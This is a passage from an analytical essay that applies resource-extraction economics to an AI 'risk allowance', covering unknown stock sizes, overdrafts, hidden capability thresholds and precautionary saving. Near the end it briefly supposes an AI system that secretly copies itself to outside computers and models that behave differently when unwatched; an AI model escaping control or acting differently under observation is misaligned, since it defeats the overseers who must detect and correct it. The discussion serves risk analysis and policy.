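The term d/r is the yearly rate at which spending declines on the known-size path, 10% in the running example. The other term is never negative, and it is large when the stock is likely to run out soon, either because the exhaustion rate is high or because spending is fast. If it exceeds d/r, spending rises. Kumar's general version holds for any utility function with diminishing returns and u(0) = 0, and replaces c × r/(1 − r) with u(c)/u′(c) − c.

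Uncertainty about the size of the stock changes Hotelling's rule of 1931. Under that rule, the value of a unit left in the ground rises at the rate of interest, because otherwise nobody would leave it there. When the size is unknown, a unit left in the ground also brings a return by lengthening the programme, so its value can rise more slowly. In the example with 0.25 points a year and an exhaustion rate of 0.2, the expected return from a longer programme is 5% a year. This covers the whole discount rate, so the value of a unit need not rise at all.

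Vislie takes a second rule from Loury's paper, which can be used to check the numbers. The value of one more unit today must equal the average utility per unit at the end of the programme, discounted back from an uncertain end date. At 0.25 points a year, the average utility per point is 1/0.25 = 4. If the chance of running out is 5% a year, the expected discount factor at a 5% discount rate is one half, so an extra point today is worth 4 × 1/2 = 2.

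### Spending under different beliefs

If the exhaustion rate is constant, the best rate of spending is constant too. Beliefs with this property follow an exponential distribution, in which larger sizes are less and less likely and there is no upper limit. With an average balance of 5 points, g is 1/5, or 0.2 per point. Setting growth to zero gives

c = d/g × (1 − r)/r = 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 points a year.

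That is half of what the planner would spend at first if the 5 points were certain. No other starting rate works. A planner who started at 0.3 would have to raise spending every year to satisfy the condition, and the required rate would become infinite within eighteen years. A planner who started at 0.2 would have to keep cutting spending and would never use more than about 4 points, however large the balance was.

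The planner spends 0.25 points a year until the stock is gone, whereas spending on the known-size path drops below that rate after about seven years. The stock lasts 20 years on average, but there is a 22% chance that it runs out within the first five. Kumar points out that this mean time does not depend on the average size of the stock. If the planner learned at the start that the average was 10 points instead of 5, the best plan would be to spend twice as fast, and the stock would still last 20 years on average.

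Loury's theorem also holds in reverse, so a constant rate of spending is best only for someone with exponential beliefs. A fixed monthly ceiling on hazard, such as the 1% per company that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, allows a constant rate. A permanent ceiling would have the right form for a planner with exponential beliefs, but 0.25 points a year is only about 0.02 points a month for all companies together, far below the 1% allowed for each company.

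For other beliefs, Kumar shows that spending eventually moves in the opposite direction to the exhaustion rate. The table compares four beliefs that each average 5 points, using a discount rate of 5% and r = 0.5.

| Belief about the balance | Exhaustion rate | Starting rate, points a year | Spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 points | none until the end | 0.50 | falls 10% a year |
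| Any size from 0 to 10 equally likely | rises | 0.33 | falls about 3% a year |
| Exponential, average 5 | constant | 0.25 | stays at 0.25 |
| Even chance of two exponentials, averages 1 and 9 | falls | 0.17 | climbs towards 0.45 |

When every size from 0 to 10 is equally likely, each further point is riskier than the one before, so the planner slows down. After 8 points, for example, the stock must run out within the next 2. In the last row, the planner thinks the balance is probably either small or large. The early points are dangerous because the balance may be small. If it lasts through the first few points, it is almost certainly large, and the planner can speed up.

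Kumar adds that when the stock has no upper limit, spending may move the other way for a finite period at the start. Spending falls to zero only if the exhaustion rate rises without limit, and otherwise levels off at a positive rate. How long the programme can last depends on the marginal value of the first unit of benefit. With a square-root utility function that value is infinite, so the planner never stops spending completely. If it is finite and the stock has a known upper limit, the best plan ends at a finite date. *How long to eat a cake of unknown size* (Kumar, 2002) had already shown this for balances with a finite number of possible sizes, and also found that uncertainty generally lengthens the planning horizon.

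A fixed AI allowance has a rising exhaustion rate, since an allowance of 8 points can never leave a balance of more than 8. Suppose the planner knows that something is left and uses the lognormal estimate of the risk already taken, with a best guess of 3 points and a tenfold range either way. The average balance is then about 5.3 points and the certainty equivalent about 4.1. Spending should start at 0.41 points a year, about a fifth below the 0.53 that a known balance of 5.3 would justify, and fall from there. The cut is much smaller than in the exponential example because the allowance caps the balance.

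Kumar considers a falling exhaustion rate realistic only for a stock with no upper limit. The balance in points has a limit, but the remaining activity in company-months may not, because a very low hazard would let even a small balance last for decades.

### How long the caution lasts

Solving the growth condition gives the whole path:

c(t) = c(0) × e^(−(d/r)t) × L(Q(t))^(−1/(1−r)).

Without the factor in L, this is the known-size path. The factor equals 1 at the start and grows as continued use rules out more of the possible stock sizes. With r = 0.5 it is 1/L². In the exponential example it grows by 10% a year, which exactly cancels the known-size path's 10% decline.

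The formula also shows where spending should start. The expected benefit at any date is proportional to c^(1−r) × L. Raising the factor in L to the power 1 − r turns it into 1/L, which cancels the L in the expected benefit. Expected benefit then falls over time just as it would for a known balance whose plan started at the same rate, so the two plans have the same total value. The known balance that is worth as much as the uncertain one is its certainty equivalent. Hence

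c(0) = (d/r) × certainty equivalent.

For r = 0.5, the certainty equivalent is the average value of the smaller of two balances drawn independently from the planner's beliefs. If the balance is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the smaller draw is 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, so the certainty equivalent is 3. For an exponential distribution with an average of 5, it is 2.5, and 10% of that is 0.25 points a year.

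Because the certainty equivalent is smaller than the average, the planner starts by spending more slowly than someone who treats the average as certain. But the factor in L keeps raising spending relative to the known-size path, and eventually the planner spends faster. Kumar's Proposition 5 shows that, for the utility function used here, if the exhaustion rate always rises or always falls, the best plan is more cautious than the plan for the average stock for at most a finite first phase. In the exponential example, this phase lasts seven years, and there is a 29% chance that the stock runs out during it. Total spending catches up after about 16 years, when both plans have used 4 points.

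The proposition compares the best plan with one drawn up at the start and never revised. A planner who updated the average remaining balance every year, and always treated it as certain, would behave differently. With exponential beliefs, that average stays at 5 points until the stock runs out, so this planner would spend 0.5 points a year throughout the programme. The best rate would be half that at every date.

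Spending at 0.5 points a year, twice the best rate, is still worth as much as a sure 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the best plan. The unrevised known-size plan, which also gives up whatever lies beyond 5 points, is worth 2.0. Spending at 0.125 points a year, half the best rate, is also worth 2.2, so in this model spending twice as fast as the best rate loses as much value as spending half as fast. This symmetry would not hold for a real allowance if exceeding it did harm of its own.

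### Learning from not having run out

The planner in these models learns only that the stock has not run out yet. After seven years at 0.25 points a year, the planner has used 1.75 points. A known stock of 5 points would have shrunk to 3.25, but if the planner's beliefs about the stock's size follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, the expected remainder is still 5 and the expected original size has risen to 6.75. Vislie calls this "good news", and it is why later spending can be higher than on the known-size path without being reckless.

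A producer who learns that the stock has not yet run out does not need a new plan. Horst, Qiu and Yang (2026) explain why in *Optimal Resource Extraction under Distribution Learning and Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*. Learning that the stock exceeds what the producer has already extracted multiplies the value of every possible plan for the future by the same number, so the ranking of the plans stays the same. The original plan already allowed for this news, because it set out what to do if the stock was still there.

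A producer can also learn about the stock from surveys and test drilling. *The Optimal Exploitation of an Unknown Reserve* leaves out such exploration, an omission Loury regretted in his abstract, but Horst and colleagues include it. They suggest treating the stock as the sum of a part that exploration gradually reveals and a part that it never reveals. In their model, the producer's long-run extraction rate depends only on the part never revealed, through its exhaustion rate at very large sizes. Two producers with the same expected reserves may therefore settle at quite different extraction rates if one thinks a very large deposit is more likely.

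For AI, outside news would come from better tests, analysis of near misses and late disclosures of incidents. Some of it could reduce the uncertainty about how much risk has already been taken. Some uncertainty would remain, because some incidents may never be found and people may still disagree about how likely each barrier was to fail.

Kemp and Long study an owner with two deposits, one of known size and one with a second layer that may or may not exist. They find that the owner should first use up the top layer of the uncertain deposit, because learning earlier whether the second layer exists helps with every later decision. In some cases the owner should even extract faster to find out sooner. This argument would be risky to apply to AI, because running a dangerous model for a year, unlike using up a layer of ore, does not reveal how much of an allowance remains.

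### The assumptions applied to AI

Kemp and Long consider only stocks whose size geology has already fixed, leaving aside future events that could change it. The risk already taken from AI is also fixed, though unknown. But the hazard of future activity depends on safeguards that do not exist yet, so treating all the uncertainty as geological covers only part of the problem.

The models also assume that once the stock is exhausted, there are no further benefits or harm. In Vislie's version, consumption drops to zero on the day the stock runs out. The AI equivalent would be a society that stops all risky development when its allowance runs out and also switches off existing models, since running them uses the allowance too. It would lose the yearly gains from AI but nothing else. Loury's argument depends on benefits ending at exhaustion, because the extra fortnight in the example is worth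 0.04 only if society would otherwise get nothing. Medicines and software from earlier years would keep helping people, so the fortnight is worth less than 0.04 and there is less reason to save. These models can't represent an overdraft, because nobody can use more of a stock than exists. Vislie (2017) comes closer with a model of extraction under the threat of a tipping point. In that model, extraction causes environmental harm as well as using up the resource, and until the threshold is reached, the best extraction rate stays below the rate that would be best without the threat.

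Relative risk aversion, r, must be below 1. If r is above 1, the utility of zero spending is minus infinity, and Kemp and Long set such cases aside because a best plan may not exist. With an exponential balance, every plan carries some chance of running out, so every plan has an expected utility of minus infinity. The restriction is easier to defend for AI than for food or oil, because zero spending means living without frontier AI, as everyone did until recently, and few people would call that infinitely bad. But the results become very sensitive to r as it approaches 1. In the exponential case, the starting rate is 1 − r times the known-size rate, so a planner with r = 0.9 should start at a tenth of the known-size rate.

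The assumption that the planner notices exhaustion at once fits AI worst. An oil company knows when a well is dry, but nothing observable happens when the cumulative hazard from AI passes 8 points. A catastrophe would not signal exhaustion either, since it could come on the first day, or not at all, even long after the allowance is gone. The planner can notice exhaustion only by measuring the risk already taken, and even a careful estimate may be off by a factor of ten. Under the ceiling that Gan describes, third-party assessors would judge each company's hazard. They could add up their monthly judgments, but the total would have the same errors.

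A planner who has spent 0.25 points a year for seven years without being stopped has learned nothing about the balance unless someone was measuring it well enough to stop the programme. Without such measurement, the reason for staying above the known-size path after year seven no longer holds. If the planner keeps to the plan anyway, total spending reaches 7.5 points after thirty years. Under the exponential beliefs that justified the plan, the chance that the allowance is overdrawn by then is 78%.

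## What happens when the allowance runs out

The planner in the last example overdraws the allowance because no signal to stop ever comes. In the cake models, the signal does come, and all benefits end that day.

An AI risk allowance could end in different ways. A regulator could order a stop, leaving society with whatever it has already gained. Spending could pass the limit without anyone knowing. Or the allowance could end in catastrophe, if AI becomes disastrous at some capability level that nobody can identify in advance. These endings call for such different amounts of caution that good advice for one can be harmful under another.

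### A forced stop that leaves existing benefits

If a regulator can measure risk well enough to halt all new risk-taking on the day the allowance runs out, society keeps the gains of earlier years and any models that add no noticeable hazard. Kumar excludes this case by assuming that zero spending is worth nothing. He notes in a footnote that without this assumption, the planner must also count the benefits that continue after the allowance runs out.

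A simple way to count them is to value the existing benefits at 1 a year and let spending of q points a year add q. Utility is then

u(q) = ln(1 + q).

The 1 is a floor on benefits, equal to what 1 point of risk a year would bring. Zero spending gives ln 1 = 0, so Kumar's results still apply, but zero now means living on the existing benefits.

With a known balance of 5 points and a discount rate of 5%, the best plan lets 1 + q fall by 5% a year, which keeps discounted marginal utility the same at every date. Adding up the spending until q reaches zero gives an equation for the starting rate:

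q − ln(1 + q) = 5 × 0.05 = 0.25.

The solution is about 0.88 points a year. Spending stops completely after 12.7 years, because people who already have the floor gain only a limited amount from the first bit of extra spending.

If the balance instead follows an exponential distribution with an average of 5 points, the exhaustion rate g is 0.2 per point and a constant rate of spending is best. Kumar's condition becomes

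(1 + q) × ln(1 + q) − q = d/g = 0.25,

which gives about 0.79 points a year. Uncertainty therefore cuts first-year spending by 11%, compared with half in the square-root example.

The cut is small because running out does less harm than in the case where society lost everything at exhaustion. Suppose the planner holds back 0.01 points, giving up 0.0056 in utility. If the balance then runs out, the saved amount extends spending by nearly five days and adds 0.0074. The net gain is 32% of the sacrifice, compared with 100% in the earlier case. At 0.79 points a year, the chance of running out is about 16% a year, and 16% of 32% is 5%, just enough to offset the discount rate. A planner who ignored the uncertainty and always spent 0.88 points a year would lose only about 0.2% of the expected value.

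These results depend on the size of the floor. The table keeps the same balance and discount rate and shrinks the existing benefits.

| Existing benefits, in points of yearly spending | Starting rate, known balance | Starting rate, exponential balance | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 71% |

As the floor approaches zero, the cut approaches 100%. With no floor and relative risk aversion (r) of 1 or more, running out is infinitely bad, so the planner may spend only what is certain to be there, which is 1 point if the balance is either 1 or 9. At r = 1 the planner starts by spending 0.05 points a year, compared with 0.3 at r = 0.5, and makes that point last forever, so it never learns whether the other 8 exist.

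A model's assumption about zero spending can therefore matter more than how uncertain the balance is. Emmerling (2015), in *Uncertainty and Natural Resources*, reached a similar conclusion for mines and oil fields, where the utility assigned to zero extraction led to very different results in two settings economists often treat as equivalent.

For AI the floor is probably well above zero, but how far above depends on what the regulator stops. A ban on training stronger models would leave today's models running. Switching those off too would lower the floor and justify more caution beforehand.

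### An overdraft that nobody notices

If no regulator can see the balance, the exponential planner cannot infer from seven quiet years at 0.25 points a year that 5 points still remain. The planner has used 1.75 points, so the average balance is now 3.25 points, and there is a 30% chance that it is already below zero. Further spending raises that chance, and waiting does not lower it. The planner therefore has to stay cautious until outside evidence arrives, such as an audit of past incidents or a better estimate of the present hazard.

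If nobody notices that the allowance has run out, a point of risk beyond the limit brings the same benefits as one within it. This differs from the cake-eating problem, where the planner is careful because the benefits might end. A planner who counts only the benefits of taking risk would have no reason to stop, so someone has to specify how bad it is to exceed the allowance.

Suppose that each overdrawn point does K times as much harm as good, and that points within the allowance count as no further harm because the decision-maker has already accepted them. The expected harm of continuing stays below the benefit until the chance of being overdrawn reaches 1/K, so the planner should stop then. If beliefs about the remaining balance are exponential with a mean of 5 points, a planner with K = 10 stops after about half a point, or two years at 0.25 points a year. With K = 2 the planner stops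 after about 3.5 points, or 14 years, and with K = 1 or less the planner never stops.

The same rule applies to the lognormal estimate of the risk already taken, which gives a one-in-five chance that an allowance of 8 points is already gone. Anyone who thinks a point beyond the allowance does more than five times as much harm as good should stop today. Someone who puts that ratio at three (K = 3) could spend about 3 more points.

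The physical danger does not jump at the limit, since the ninth point adds about as much to the chance of catastrophe as the eighth. The right size for K depends on where the allowance came from. If the decision-maker set it by weighing benefits against harm, a point just beyond the limit does only slightly more harm than good, and K is a little above 1. If the allowance is a promise to the people who bear the risk and never chose it, breaking it does a further wrong, and K might be 10 or 100. Either way, the penalty should grow with each point over the limit, because a planner who faced a single fixed penalty and suspected that the limit was already broken would have little reason to stop.

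### Catastrophe at a hidden level of capability

In the remaining case, exhausting the allowance is itself the catastrophe. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) defines a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces society's consumption to zero, and distinguishes temporary catastrophes from irreversible ones. Radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant is temporary because it reduces welfare only for a time. Accidentally using up a resource that has no substitute is irreversible, and for the planner it amounts to the end of the future. Permanent loss of control over AI would be of this second kind.

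For AI, the hidden limit could be a level of capability. Suppose that capability runs from today's level, 0, up to 10, and that the level at which it becomes catastrophic is equally likely to lie anywhere between. The present world is worth 8 a year, each further level adds 1 a year, and crossing the threshold destroys everything at once. A planner who advances to level Q survives with a chance of 1 − Q/10, so the expected yearly benefit is

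(1 − Q/10) × (8 + Q).

The expected benefit is largest at Q = 1, so the planner advances one level and stops. At that point, another level would add 1 a year, but the step hazard is 1 in 9 per level and the planner stands to lose 9 a year, so the gain equals the expected loss. Even so, advancing that one level is a poor bargain that anyone moderately averse to risk would refuse, because the planner accepts a 10% chance of losing everything to raise the expected benefit from 8 to 8.1.

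The economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel worked out the general form of this problem in 1994, with the event following as soon as the threshold is crossed. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) restates their result and proves it under weaker assumptions. A planner who starts low advances to a certain level and then stops for good, while one who has already gone beyond that level and survived stays there. In the example, someone who has reached level 3 safely should not go on, because the next step is now riskier and there is more to lose. Going back would give up benefits without making anyone safer, because the model treats every survived level as safe and ignores any danger that persists there.

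Here the allowance becomes a limit on capability. Eight points of cumulative hazard corresponds to a 7.7% chance of catastrophe, which a planner with these beliefs reaches at capability level 0.77. Reaching that level without a catastrophe shows that the threshold is higher, but it does not restore the allowance.

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, applied this kind of learning to climate change in a numerical model of the economy and the climate. Their policymaker does not know at what temperature the climate will tip, and learns about the threshold by watching how the system responds. The working version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), assumes the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest warming so far and 4.27°C. As the world warms without tipping, that range shrinks, so each further tenth of a degree becomes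 riskier. The chance that the next tenth tips the climate is about 3% at 0.7°C of warming and about 8% at 3°C. The possibility of tipping lowers optimal peak warming by up to half a degree, from 3.3°C to 2.8°C.

Stopping at the edge of the known safe region is possible only if the risky quantity stops rising soon after the decision to stop. In a version of the model where temperature responds at once to carbon dioxide, Lemoine and Traeger find that the best policy holds temperature at the highest safe level for most of a century. When they include the delay in warming, that plateau disappears, because temperature peaks only after carbon dioxide has begun to fall. AI capability has a similar lag. After a developer stops training, users keep finding better tools and methods for existing models, so capability can rise past the highest level that people have already survived.

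### When more uncertainty means less caution

In *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, Brozović and Schlenker (2011) found that a planner who knows less about a threshold should stay further away from it, but only up to a point. In their model, a manager decides each year how much pollution to allow into an ecosystem, such as phosphorus into a lake. Above a threshold, the lake recycles extra phosphorus and becomes worse for everyone, and random shocks can push it across in either direction. As the manager becomes less sure where the threshold lies, the best policy may at first allow less pollution and then, when uncertainty becomes very large, allow more. The full analysis appears in an earlier version, *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management* (2007).

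Caution is worth only as much as the danger it removes. Suppose a manager plans to operate 1 unit below the best guess of the threshold and considers cutting back by another 0.1. Beliefs about the threshold follow a normal distribution. If its standard deviation is 0.2, the threshold is almost certainly well above the planned level, so the cut makes almost no difference. With a standard deviation of 1, the cut lowers the chance of crossing the threshold by 2.3 percentage points. With 5 it lowers the chance by 0.8 points, and with 20 by only 0.2. In the last two cases the chance of crossing is above 40%, but a small step back hardly reduces it.

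The blog Pannell Discussions gives an even starker example. If the threshold is known to be 0.50, keeping a variable from rising from 0.49 to 0.51 prevents a certain disaster. If 0.50 is just the best guess, the same restraint lowers the chance of a bad outcome by only 4%.

In the capability example, where the catastrophe cannot be undone, wider uncertainty around the same average threshold makes the planner more careful. A planner who knew that the threshold was 5 would stop just below it. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 6, the planner would stop at 4. For a range from 2 to 8 the best stopping level is 2, and for 0 to 10 it is 1. The planner relaxes only when the upper limit alone rises. If the range runs from 0 to 20, the best stopping level is 6, but the average threshold is then 10 instead of 5. Lemoine and Traeger find the same relaxation when they raise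 their upper limit from 4.27°C towards 9°C, which brings the best policy close to what it would be without a tipping point.

Brozović and Schlenker assume that the lake can recover, and they expect that an irreversible threshold would give the manager more incentive to avoid crossing it. They report that earlier studies of irreversible catastrophes found that more risk could lead to either more or less precaution. The economist Florian Diekert also describes both outcomes, with the choice between a safe minimum standard and less precaution depending on how the cost of control compares with the reduction in risk. Brozović and Schlenker's result is therefore a weak reason to relax about AI, but a better reason to doubt very small precautions, because a planner who has almost no idea where the threshold lies gains little from one slightly weaker model.

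### A catastrophe that may already be under way

Treating survived levels as safe assumes that the catastrophe comes as soon as we cross an unknown threshold. In Liski and Salanié's model, it comes after a random delay, and nobody can observe the crossing. They compare the planner to a skater who hears the ice crack and may still have time to turn back before it breaks. They use "the legacy of the past" for the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet happened.

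The legacy fades with time. Suppose an advance had a 10% chance of triggering a catastrophe, and that the average delay is two years. Under their assumption of an exponential delay, the probability that it is on its way is

0.1 × e^(−t/2) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−t/2))

after t quiet years, which is 3.9% after two years and 0.9% after five. With an average delay of ten years, it is still 6.3% after five. A survived level therefore becomes safe only gradually, and a developer who releases a stronger model every few months adds new suspicion faster than the old suspicion fades.

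A high legacy can call for opposite policies, depending on whether cutting back would soften a catastrophe already on its way. One of Liski and Salanié's examples is a budget of unknown size for total carbon emissions, which they describe as an extension of Kemp's cake. If cutting emissions would do little to soften the damage, a higher legacy makes the best policy less cautious. The planner uses the budget at full speed before stopping, and above a critical legacy never stops, which makes the catastrophe certain. They call this fatalism. If cutting emissions would soften the damage and the legacy is high enough, the planner cuts sharply at first, waits until the suspicion that a catastrophe is on its way fades, and then returns to the earlier level but not beyond it.

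The delay also weakens the deterrent. In the capability example, a planner facing immediate catastrophe stops at level 1. With an average delay of ten years and a 5% discount rate, a planner who can advance at once goes to level 3.5 and accepts a 35% chance of triggering the catastrophe instead of 10%. The planner accepts more risk because a later loss counts for less and the benefits continue until it arrives. For someone who refuses to discount lives lost later, the delay would not make the loss count for less.

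Fatalism follows only because the model assumes that a catastrophe cannot be stopped once triggered. An AI system that had secretly copied itself to outside computers might still be found and shut down, so money spent looking for such systems would have value, and that value would rise with the legacy. The model's other policy, cutting back early and resuming later, is easier to defend for AI, provided the pause reduces the harm a hidden system could do.

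### Which ending fits AI

How the allowance runs out depends on the danger. Misuse has no clear threshold. If a model can help someone engineer a pandemic, there is some chance of one every month that the model is available, and a quiet year doesn't make the next one safe. This risk adds up, and nobody notices when the total passes the limit. Loss of control may well have a threshold, because a system too weak to escape its operators does little lasting harm whatever its goals. But two models with similar test scores may differ in what they can do and in how they behave when nobody is watching, so one company's safe experience at a given level is weak evidence about another company's model. Developers also found or disclosed some of the incidents of 2026 only months later, so assuming that people learn of problems immediately would be a mistake.

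Overall, when the allowance runs out, the planner is best described as exceeding it without noticing. The next model's step hazard might be large, and one possible reason is a hidden threshold. The planner can count that hazard against the allowance before each advance.

Confusing a forced stop with a catastrophe can reverse the advice on how fast to spend. Larger existing benefits justify faster spending if running out forces a stop, because society then loses less, but slower spending if running out causes a catastrophe, because society loses those benefits too. In the capability example, the planner would stop at level 3 if the present world were worth 4 a year instead of 8, and would not advance at all if it were worth 10.

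Spending 0.79 points a year would be reckless without the forced stop. Under the exponential beliefs behind that figure, a planner who kept spending at that rate would have a 79% chance of an overdraft after ten years. The planner who spends 0.25 points a year has about the same chance after thirty years.

A regulator can try to keep the allowance from being exceeded unnoticed by ordering a halt when the estimated risk reaches it. If that estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, half of these orders will come after the allowance is gone. To order the halt earlier, the regulator must decide how much worse a late stop is than an early one, which requires a figure for K.

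## Risk aversion and prudence: how far uncertainty should cut spending

K describes how much a planner minds an overdraft. The planner's attitude to ordinary uncertainty has so far been packed into relative risk aversion, r, and that single number does several jobs. It measures dislike of gambles as well as dislike of uneven spending. In the usual utility function it fixes prudence as well, and prudence decides how far a riskier balance should cut present spending. (Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of not knowing the odds themselves, matters most for an unknown hazard.)

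### A balance of 2 or 8 points

Suppose a programme has two periods, with no discounting. The balance is equally likely to be 2 or 8 points. The planner learns which at the end of the first period and then spends whatever is left. If the balance were known to be 5, the planner would spend 2.5 points in each period.

Under uncertainty, the best first-period spending x makes the value of one more unit now equal to its average value later:

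x^(−r) = ½ × (2 − x)^(−r) + ½ × (8 − x)^(−r).

For r = 1, where utility is the logarithm of spending, this reduces to 4x² − 30x + 32 = 0, and x is 1.29. The planner then has either 0.71 or 6.71 points left. An extra point would be worth 1.40 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. The average, 0.78, equals the value of an extra point now. If the planner were sure of having the average remainder, 3.71 points, an extra point later would be worth only 0.27, and there would be no reason to hold so much back.

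With r = 0.5 the planner spends 1.41 points in the first period, and with r = 2 it spends 1.17. As r grows without limit, only the worst case counts, so the planner splits 2 points evenly and spends 1 in the first period.

### Why disliking gambles is not enough

A planner can be averse to risk and still not cut spending in response to uncertainty. For example, a planner with the quadratic utility function u(c) = 10c − c²/2 has diminishing returns and would turn down any fair bet. But marginal utility is 10 − c, a straight line, so its average over two outcomes equals its value at the average outcome. The planner therefore spends 2.5 points, as if the balance were known to be 5. If the balance turns out to be 2, the planner has already overspent by half a point. A regulator who puts the average balance into a formula and ignores the spread behaves like this planner.

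Uncertainty cuts early spending only when marginal utility is convex, meaning it rises faster and faster as spending falls towards zero. Bad outcomes then raise the average value of a later point by more than good outcomes lower it. If marginal utility is concave, uncertainty increases early spending. For example, with a marginal utility of 100 − c² and a balance equally likely to be 4 or 6 points, the best first-period spending is 2.6, compared with 2.5 if the balance were known to be 5.

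The lecture notes *Resource Extraction under Uncertainty* prove the general result for a stock whose size the planner learns after one period. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of the distribution of stock sizes to the tails without changing the average. It lowers first-period extraction when marginal utility is convex and raises it when marginal utility is concave.

### Kimball's measure of prudence

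Hayne Leland in 1968 and Agnar Sandmo in 1970 showed that convex marginal utility makes people save against risk. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, worked out how much they save. He called the propensity to "prepare and forearm oneself" against uncertainty prudence, and distinguished it from risk aversion, which is how much one dislikes uncertainty and would avoid it if possible.

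His measure takes the standard formula for risk aversion and moves it up by one derivative. Absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′, and absolute prudence is −u‴/u″. Half the variance of a small risk times absolute risk aversion gives the sure sum a person would pay to be rid of it. Half the variance times absolute prudence gives the precautionary premium, the sure loss that would change present spending by as much as the risk does:

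precautionary premium ≈ ½ × prudence × variance.

For the utility function in these examples, prudence is (r + 1)/c, where c is average later spending. In the example with r = 1, the planner expects to have 3.71 points left, so prudence is 2/3.71, or 0.54. The variance of the balance is 9 because each outcome is 3 points from the average. The premium is therefore 2.42 points, so the planner acts as though the balance were 2.58 points and spends half of it, 1.29 points.

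The formula happens to be exact in that case, but for other values of r it is only an approximation, and a poor one for a risk this large. With r = 0.5 it gives 1.53 points instead of the correct 1.41. With r = 2 it gives 0.87 instead of 1.17, and 0.87 is less than someone planning only for the worst case would spend. For a balance as uncertain as the one for AI, Kimball's approximation would exaggerate how much spending should depend on the exact value of r.

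### The low balance matters more than the degree of aversion

The table shows first-period spending for three pairs of equally likely balances, each pair averaging 5 points. If the balance were known to be 5, first-period spending would be 2.50 in every case.

| Balance | r close to 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | Worst case only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 6 | 2.40 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
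| 2 or 8 | 1.60 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

When the balance could be either 2 or 8 points, a planner with relative risk aversion r = 2 spends 1.33 points less than one who knows the balance is 5. Two thirds of that cut remains even when r is close to zero and the planner hardly minds gambles, because relative prudence is r + 1, which does not fall below 1. Quadrupling r from 0.5 to 2 lowers spending by 17%, whereas lowering the smaller possible balance from 2 points to 1 nearly halves spending.

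Mistakes about r also do little harm. If the right value is 1 and the planner uses 0.5 or 2, the loss is equivalent to cutting spending by about 0.6% in both periods. So a committee that can't agree on its risk aversion could still agree on a rate, provided it agrees on how small the balance might be.

The low balance largely determines the best first-period spending even when it is unlikely. If the chance of 2 points is only one in ten and the balance is otherwise 8, the average is 7.4, and a planner who treated this as certain would spend 3.7 points in the first period. With r = 1, the best amount to spend in that period is 1.76 points.

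This depends on an extra point becoming extremely valuable as spending nears zero. If society also has existing benefits worth 1 point of spending per period, and utility is ln(1 + q) as in the forced-stop example, first-period spending on a balance of 2 or 8 rises from 1.29 to 1.5. The example also assumes that some of the allowance is left. If it may already be gone, the low balance is zero or less, any spending might overdraw it, and the answer depends on K again.

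### Separating dislike of gambles from dislike of uneven years

In the usual utility function, a planner who is twice as averse to gambles is automatically twice as averse to uneven spending. Kimball and Weil (1992), in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*, used preferences that let the two vary separately. The planner first replaces the uncertain later spending with its certainty equivalent, using aversion to gambles (call it a). Then the planner compares that sure amount with present spending, using aversion to unevenness (call it b). Economists often describe the second attitude by its reciprocal, 1/b, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. For small risks, the strength of the precautionary motive is

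a × (1 + 1/b).

If a and b both equal r, this is r + 1, which is Kimball's measure. With the same preferences, the balance of 2 or 8 points gives these first-period rates.

| | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.73 |
| a = 1 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| a = 2 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.17 |

Aversion to gambles lowers spending. Aversion to unevenness raises it, because a planner who wants steady benefits will not accept a very lean first period while waiting for news. The two effects partly cancel under the usual utility function, which moves along the diagonal from 1.41 to 1.17, and this is one reason r made so little difference before. A planner who strongly dislikes gambles but doesn't mind a lean period should start at 0.85 points, which is lower than the usual function gives at any value of r.

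Kimball and Weil also show that a planner with quadratic utility may no longer ignore risk when its aversion to risk differs from its aversion to uneven spending over time. If its aversion to risk is stronger, uncertainty raises present spending.

Epaulard and Pommeret (2003), in *Optimally eating a stochastic cake*, applied preferences of this kind to a non-renewable resource, with uncertainty about both the stock and technical progress. They find that extraction depends crucially on whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below 1. A simplified model shows how that can happen. Suppose that the remaining balance, besides being spent, rises or falls at random by some percentage each year, with a standard deviation of σ and no trend. The best yearly spending, as a share of the remaining balance, is then

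d/b + (1/b − 1) × a × σ²/2.

With a discount rate d of 5% and b = 0.5, the share is 10% when σ is zero. When σ is 20%, it rises to 11% for a planner with a = 0.5 and 14% for one with a = 2, so more aversion to gambles means faster spending. With b = 2, the share is 2.5% when σ is zero, and when σ is 20% it falls to 2% for a = 0.5 and 0.5% for a = 2. With b = 1, uncertainty does not affect the share.

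Unlike the fixed but unknown balance in the 2-or-8 example, or an oil deposit of unknown size, a balance that keeps changing becomes riskier the longer a planner waits. A planner who doesn't mind benefits varying from year to year spends before the next shock, while one who needs steady benefits saves in case the shock is bad. An allowance measured in company-months of activity could behave like a changing balance, because each new model or safeguard changes how much activity a point will cover.

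### Aversion to a short programme

In 2006 the economist Antoine Bommier described a way in which risk aversion makes people less patient. Most models of an uncertain lifetime are risk-neutral about its length, so without discounting they rate twenty more years for certain as highly as an even chance of ten or thirty. Someone who prefers the certain twenty years will give extra weight to early benefits, because late benefits come only if the person has already been lucky enough to live long.

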